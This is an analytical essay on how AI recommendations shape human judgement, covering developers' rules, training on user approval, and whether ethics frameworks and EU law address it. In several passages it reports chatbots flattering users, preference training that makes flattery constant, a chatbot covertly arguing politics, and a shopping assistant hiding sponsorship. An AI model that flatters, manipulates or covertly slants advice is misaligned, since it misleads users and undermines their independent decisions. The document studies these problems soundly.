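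The argument for deferring to a system with a good track record does not apply to value questions, so staying silent on them has a different justification. For example, a system could give a family facts about an ageing parent's care and ask what matters most to them, without recommending a decision. The finance experiment does not show how people would respond to this approach, and some would probably turn to a chatbot that gives verdicts. A milder option is to make the system look less neutral. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant when it was presented as having values, and the measure did not interrupt their work.

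### Developers' rules for model behaviour

Developers decide how a chatbot behaves by default, so a good rule can protect people who will never take a training course or write down reasons for their decisions. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, dependence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help that teaches her. The constitution also says Claude should not flatter users or try to make them more reliant on it. When a person depends on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support and show that it cares about her having other sources of it.

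Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all the same way could affect society far more than one person could. The document applies to Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models", and some specialised models do not fully fit it. An office that buys a specialised model therefore cannot assume that all these rules apply.

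The reflection test avoids treating every lost skill as a harm. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that a person who uses GPS and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. The test is hard to apply because Claude has to guess what a user would endorse, often from a single conversation.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses this difficulty more directly. Human agency is one of the five main values in the version of 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the central passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need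 it, and that a model which privately decides what someone really wants undermines their agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

OpenAI says the model should help people reflect and then leave the decision to them. For example, it may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if she had already changed her mind. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another example from OpenAI's document, in which the model compares job offers. The model may take into account that the user once said she wanted predictable hours, as long as it tells her it is assuming this and lets her correct it.

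Under the Spec, the model should also avoid slanting its answers to please the user. If a user says she is a committed Democrat and then asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should give her both supporters' and critics' views. Users and the companies that build products on the model can still explicitly request a particular perspective. The rule therefore limits slant based on the model's guesses about what a user wants to hear, but not slant that a company requests. Researchers had instructed the chatbot that covertly argued politics for eight weeks, so its slant did not come from such guesses.

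Mowshowitz finds many of the new examples too easy to teach the model much about difficult cases. He disagrees with one of the harder ones, in which a user has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and later asks for a cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should remind her of the earlier instruction and order the cake if she explicitly overrides it. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. Both positions claim to respect her choices, but OpenAI's lets the later one prevail, while his gives more weight to the earlier one.

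A written rule has no effect unless models follow it. OpenAI said when it published the new Spec that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It defines this as unhealthy attachment that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour.

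That is a large improvement by the company's own measure, but a relative reduction does not show how many bad replies remain. An 80 per cent reduction could be a fall from 10 per cent to 2 or from 1 per cent to 0.2. The tests also concern emotional attachment, so a model could pass them and still steer its users' judgement calls. A better test of independent thinking would repeat the farming experiment without assigning the model a side to favour. Researchers could give two groups the same judgement call, one with the model's help and one without, and measure how far their choices differed.

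### Training on users' approval

Developers' training methods can work against their written rules. In a common method, people compare a chatbot's replies, and a preference model learns to predict which reply they will like. The developer then trains the chatbot to give replies that the preference model scores highly. Most of these comparisons record what people like at the time, not what they think of the advice a month later.

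Training can turn users' slight preference into something a chatbot always does. Suppose users prefer a flattering reply to a candid one 55 per cent of the time. A chatbot that has learned to give the reply more likely to be rated higher will flatter them every time, although they would have preferred the candid reply nearly half the time.

Claude's users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average, so the danger is not only theoretical. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificially generated requests, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for disempowerment. Developers now often add training data based on documents such as a constitution, but human feedback is still central.

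Asking users for ratings later might help, since those who had already acted against their values gave much lower ratings. But developers would get fewer ratings and wait longer for them, and users who had come to believe something false would still give high ratings. Sharma and colleagues also accept that high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If so, a developer that trains its model not to satisfy that wish is overruling its users for their own good, which is the paternalism OpenAI warns against.

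### When resisting advice makes decisions worse

A measure that makes people more sceptical improves accuracy only if the system is wrong often enough. Let e be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, g the number of percentage points the measure adds to people's accuracy in those cases, and l the number it takes away when the system is right. The measure improves accuracy overall when

e × g > (1 − e) × l

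In the meal experiment, forcing people to think first raised accuracy by about 19 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right, so it improved accuracy overall only if the system was wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. With a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The estimate of the loss is uncertain, and if the loss were 1 point, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. As a system becomes more accurate, a smaller loss on its correct answers is enough for a general push towards scepticism to do more harm than good.

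Many systems are already more accurate than the people they advise. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) analyses clinical data in which clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians alone but not better than the model alone. A hospital that made those clinicians more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors would probably harm patients. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists in two of three departments found engaging with AI recommendations so burdensome that they stopped using them. An extra form or a compulsory pause could have the same effect elsewhere, and staff would then lose the good advice too.

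This is a reason to apply strong measures selectively. An organisation that knows its system's error rates can reserve strong measures for the types of case where the system often fails, and use occasional planted errors for the rest. Judgement calls are different, because rejecting the system's advice on them doesn't reduce accuracy. If the imagined ministry could identify the borderline applications in advance, it could let officials accept the score in the 900 clear cases and have them decide the other 100 before seeing the score. The outcomes of those 100 applications would then depend once more on whether a strict or a lenient official handled them.

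## Do AI ethics frameworks and laws deal with it adequately?

If an office lets officials decide borderline cases before they see the AI system's score, the office pays for the extra time, while the benefit goes to applicants who will probably never hear about it. Most measures against undue influence have this weakness, so many organisations won't adopt them unless someone requires them to. Governments, companies and international bodies have written dozens of ethics frameworks for AI since the mid-2010s, and the European Union (EU) has turned some of the same ideas into law.

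To deal with influence, a framework or law should do three things. It should identify influence on the decision-maker as a problem, because an organisation that looks only for errors and discrimination would find nothing wrong with the imagined benefits system. It should require somebody to measure the influence, since people's own accounts of it are unreliable. And it should make clear who has to act, because otherwise the developer, the employer and the official can each leave the job to the others.

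### What 84 guidelines mention

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that companies, public bodies and other organisations had issued by April 2019. They grouped the contents under 11 principles and counted how many documents mentioned each. Transparency, which included explainability, appeared in 73 documents (87 per cent), justice and fairness in 68 (81 per cent), and freedom and autonomy in 34 (40 per cent).

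Even 34 overstates the number of documents that deal with influence, because the category covers anything about consent, choice or empowerment. Manipulation was only one of many topics, and some of the documents were concerned with freedom of expression, control over personal data or the freedom to use a preferred platform.

Another 28 documents discussed trust, and most of them aimed to increase it. Jobin and colleagues found one guideline that explicitly warned against trusting AI too much. An organisation that raises trust by following the others will make its system more influential, whether or not that influence is warranted.

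Such counts are a rough guide, since a document can mention a principle without calling for any action. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines differed widely on what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. The counts also predate ChatGPT, as does *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), which extended this kind of review to 200 documents.

### Four frameworks

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission, goes furthest on paper. The first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight. AI systems should help people make informed decisions, and people should be able to oversee them. Oversight can mean intervening in every decision, monitoring the system as it runs, or deciding whether to use it at all. The full guidelines also warn that AI systems can shape behaviour in ways that are hard to detect, and they list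 manipulation, deception and herding among the threats to autonomy.

The group followed this in July 2020 with the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, a checklist for developers and users of AI. It asks whether a system could make its users over-rely on it or interfere with their decisions in some other unintended way, and whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this. These are the right questions, but the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment. An organisation could answer that it has a procedure because it shows users a disclaimer, without having to find out whether the disclaimer works.

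The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They list individual autonomy among the values that everyone who develops or runs AI systems should respect, and mention human agency and oversight as a safeguard. The OECD defines an AI system partly by its ability to produce outputs, such as recommendations, that can influence their environment. But the principles include no specific duty about how those recommendations influence the people who receive them.

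UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. It says that people will sometimes rely on AI systems because they work well, but that the choice to give up control remains a human one and responsibility stays with people. It also asks governments to encourage research into how long-term interaction with AI affects people, especially the young. This comes closer to measurement than the OECD does, although a government could fund such research without any ministry examining its own systems. Saying that the choice remains human does not help much in the cases where influence is hardest to notice, such as that of the farming analysts, who never chose to give up control over how to measure yield.

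The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and a companion profile on generative AI in 2024. The profile is unusually precise about influence. One of its 12 risks concerns how people and AI systems work together, including automation bias, overreliance and emotional entanglement. It also includes algorithm aversion, so NIST counts the rejection of good advice as a risk too. The profile suggests tracking the results of people's work with AI systems and recording when staff override them, though override rates alone are a poor measure of influence, as the last section explained.

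The table applies the three tests to these frameworks.

| Framework | Does it name influence on the decision-maker? | Does it ask anyone to measure it? | Who should act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Yes, as overreliance and interference with decisions | No | Developers and users of AI, voluntarily |
| OECD | Only indirectly, as a matter of autonomy | No | Everyone involved with a system |
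| UNESCO | Partly, as giving up control | Only through general research | Mainly governments |
| NIST | Yes, as automation bias and overreliance | It suggests tracking results and overrides | Organisations that adopt the framework |

The two most specific documents are voluntary, and none of the four calls for organisations to compare the decisions staff make with a system's help to those they would make without it. General principles still have some use. The expert group wrote about human agency before chatbots were common, and its wording applies to them unchanged, whereas a detailed rule about risk scores would already look dated.

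### The ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain practices outright, including some kinds of manipulation. Under Article 5, companies may not sell or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

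This wording is closer to a definition of influence than anything in the four frameworks, because it compares a person's decision with the one she would otherwise have made. The article also covers harm to other people, so it could apply if a system manipulated an official into wrongly refusing an applicant.

However, little of the influence researchers have measured would meet all these conditions. The Princeton shopping assistant hid which books were sponsored, which may well count as deception, but buying the wrong book rarely causes significant harm. The agents in the farming experiment argued honestly for their side. The system in the imagined ministry is strict on borderline cases because of where engineers set a cut-off, and setting a cut-off is not a manipulative technique.

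Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban does not clearly cover someone who turns to a chatbot after a break-up, although Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of potential disempowerment in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The narrowness is deliberate and mostly reasonable. A law against changing people's minds would ban advertising, teaching and good medical advice. A ban suits behaviour that is never acceptable, but the same recommendation can help one user and harm another.

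The Act also places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025, independent experts wrote a code of practice for the Commission. Developers who sign it must evaluate four large-scale risks. One is harmful manipulation, which means the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, including people who make high-stakes decisions. The code therefore comes close to passing all three tests. But signing is voluntary, and the word "strategic" probably excludes a lean that emerges unintentionally from training.

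### The duty to keep overseers aware

Article 14 deals with ordinary professional use of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment and public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The company that develops the system, called the provider, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), those people must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

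Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act is, to their knowledge, the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The European Parliament had earlier warned, citing experiments, that people might trust AI more than their own judgement. The final Act keeps the term "automation bias" but says almost nothing about its causes or remedies.

One problem is that the EU AI Act gives the duty to address automation bias to the provider, while many of the causes lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not how many cases a clerk has to finish in a day or what happens to her if she overrides the score. Article 26, however, requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14,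 so that deployers also have to make their staff aware of automation bias. Their reading is plausible, but no one can rely on it until a court agrees.

Making clerks in the Polish job centres aware of automation bias, as Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act aims to do, would probably have achieved very little, because their main problems were lack of time and fear of supervisors. Article 26's requirement that human overseers have the necessary authority would have helped them more, provided that somebody enforced it.

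Another gap is that making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty under Article 14 as only telling people that the bias exists. A similar note did not stop students in Tao and colleagues' experiment from accepting flawed suggestions. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, Laux and Ruschemeier think it should oblige providers to reduce the bias, not just mention it.

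Laux and Ruschemeier would address automation bias through harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act. These standards could refer to the current state of research, so that the required measures would change with new findings, or could include a checklist verified by psychologists. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best method, but they expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to adopt such an expensive one.

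The duty is also one-sided. The Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion or any other psychological bias. A provider that wants to be safe may therefore design a system that makes overseers reject too many of its recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred this, because a person who wrongly rejects a recommendation has kept the decision in human hands. The harm falls on others, such as a patient whose doctor dismisses the system's correct diagnosis.

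Finally, Article 6(3) lets providers decide, without a regulator's approval, that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, in which case Article 14 does not apply. One ground is that the system checks a completed human assessment for unusual patterns and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review, though a system can influence people even if it is not meant to. However, a system that profiles individuals in one of these fields always counts as high-risk, so Article 14 would almost certainly cover a score like the Polish one, which sorted people by their personal characteristics.

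### Proving that influence occurred

The duty would be hard to enforce even if everyone agreed on what it means. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a court usually examines one or a few decisions, while psychologists need many to detect a bias. Re-creating an office's work as an experiment after something has gone wrong would usually cost too much. They expect courts to depend on experts who review the conditions under which the official worked, for example by checking from time stamps whether the official spent long enough on a case.

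The imagined ministry shows how poorly individual claims address the problem. Officials using the system refuse 80 of every 100 borderline applicants, and officials working alone would have refused 50. If the system never led to an approval that officials alone would have refused, then 30 of the 80 were refused because of it, and the chance that any one of the 80 is among those 30 is 37.5 per cent. If a court asks whether the system's influence probably changed an applicant's result, all 80 will lose, including the 30 whose results it did change. A regulator who could compare all the decisions with those made without the system would see the effect at once.

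The other difficulty is that people may not know what the unbiased decision would have been. In Laux and Ruschemeier's recruitment example, a provider sets a rule that the selection rate for any group must be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. A company interviews 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the rule. The person overseeing the system may still judge that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law does not oblige her to adopt the provider's statistic. If she lets the selection stand, it is unclear whether she has shown automation bias, good judgement or a bias of her own.

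### When the duties begin

No court has heard these arguments under Article 14, because its duties do not apply yet. The EU originally planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

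The amendment sets two new dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The Act's grace period exempts many systems already on the market by those dates, unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities get extra time but no permanent exemption.

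The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, and the delay did not weaken it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent site about the Act, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two new prohibited practices. But officials who use high-risk systems, and the people they make decisions about, will wait 16 months longer for Article 14's protection. The extra time gives the writers of standards a chance to include research findings on overreliance.

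### Credit scores and the meaning of "automated"

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented. Read literally, the rule would not cover a decision in which a clerk's only role was to press the final button.

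SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores and banks decided about loans. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2023. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, make its staff fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

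This is the closest European law comes to testing how much a system influences people, because the answer depends on what happens in practice and not on who signs. But a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be right to do so, and the refusal rate doesn't show what its staff would have decided without the score. Where the law permits an automated decision, the applicant can usually demand human intervention as a remedy, but if the person who intervenes sees the same score, it may influence her in the same way as it did the first person.

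### Twelve false assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some are about the technology, for example that a system will hand control to a person in unusual cases. Others are about the person, for example that they will know what to do and be in a fit state to do it.

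The assumptions most relevant to influence are that automation does not affect human judgement and that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final say on whether someone went into custody or onto a rehabilitation programme, but frequently followed the prediction. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding on its own and to organise oversight accordingly. This would be useful because organisations would have to take precautions before anyone had proved that the system was in control.

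Organisations also assume that overseers have the power to act. When exams were cancelled in 2020, the English regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but managers set targets for how many they issued, and many went out without a proper review. These failures had more to do with authority and incentives than with psychology, so telling the staff about automation bias would not have helped.

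The EDPS also reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This gives less reason to expect that a human overseer will catch discrimination that a developer has missed, although the finding concerns bias against applicants and provides little evidence about judgement calls.

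The EDPS paper goes further on measurement than any of the frameworks. It recommends regular outside audits that cover how far staff depend on a system and whether they should record their own judgement before they see its output. Its example is an audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that officers followed the system in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure has the same limits as the Polish one, and the EDPS accepts that it may simply reflect trust in the tool.

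The paper has no legal force and offers no legal interpretation. It also covers cases that don't involve influence, such as the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was watching television. The EDPS recommends several measures that it is wary of elsewhere, including explanations, which it warns can increase overreliance.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green's criticism is more radical, since he thinks oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence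 mostly shows they cannot.

If he is right, the rules create a false sense of security and give governments a reason to use algorithms that would otherwise be unacceptable. A tool too unreliable to decide on its own becomes permissible once an official has to approve its output. If it then harms somebody, the agency can more easily avoid responsibility by pointing to the official who signed, and the vendor by saying that the tool only gave advice.

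A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling fits this description well. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about the tool's limitations. The limit depends on judges being able to tell how much a score affected them. The farming analysts and the estate agents in Requarth's example could not reliably do this, and the experiments with warnings give little reason to expect the written warning to help.

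Green wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. In the imagined ministry, people entitled to choose how strict the cut-off should be would then review it, which in Lazar's terms answers the question of "who". This would happen only if the ministry's evidence included how its officials decided without the system.

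The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping, as the Allegheny County hotline shows. A better rule would let an agency rely on human oversight if it can show that its staff, like the hotline's, have their own information and the time and freedom to use it. Much of the evidence on oversight concerns people who made worse decisions by overriding a good algorithm, which is a reason to avoid depending on overrides, not to reject the algorithm. Approval before adoption could be slow, as Caputo's example of the air quality standard suggests.

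### Enforcement or a different safeguard

Even if most of these criticisms are right, there is a good case that the existing principles cover influence and only need enforcement. The expert group's checklist includes questions about overreliance, the AI Act requires effective oversight, and the Court of Justice has already looked beyond whether a human formally made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier base their stronger reading of Article 14 on its existing text. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendment expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. The high-risk duties have not begun, so it is too early to say that they have failed.

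The opposing view is that these rules rely on human judgement as a safeguard even though the system affects that judgement. A guard can check a machine for faults if the machine does not change how she sees them, but a recommendation can influence an official who reads it before forming a view. Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this difficulty in a 1983 paper on automation that the EDPS quotes. She wrote that designers install a machine because it does a job better than a person, then ask the person to check that it is doing the job well.

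Enforcement would help considerably where errors can be checked. An employer that gave its staff enough time, protected those who disagreed, and tested them with known errors would be following the spirit of Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, and the evidence suggests that many of its staff would catch more errors. For these decisions, the dispute is mainly about money and political will.

Article 14 would do much less for judgement calls. It is about "over-relying", which implies that relying less would have been better. The imagined officials do not over-rely on the score in borderline cases, since either answer is defensible. Even if Article 14 were perfectly enforced, the 30 applicants would therefore still go without their allowance, and nobody would be found to have done anything wrong. People who hold the opposing view are right here, because the principle does not cover the problem.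 A law that did would have to require a reason for a shift in decisions and someone responsible for it, even if no single decision was mistaken.

The Act leaves a different gap for private individuals. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to have knee surgery is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use from that definition, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Nobody but the patient oversees the chatbot's advice. Article 5 protects her from manipulation that causes serious harm, but not from advice that gives slightly too much or too little weight to what matters to her. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written for their own models cover her situation more fully than these laws do, but the companies can change those rules at any time.

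Current frameworks and laws don't require anyone to measure how much AI recommendations change human decisions, and such a requirement would not need a new theory of autonomy. A regulator could require large deployers of high-risk systems to withhold the recommendation in a small random sample of cases, where this would not endanger anyone, and publish how the decisions differ. The ministry would discover within a few months that it had become stricter, and the minister would have to defend or reverse the change. A rural clinic that treats 20 patients a month could not learn much this way, so for small deployers the duty would have to fall on the developer or on a regulator that pools results from hundreds of clinics.
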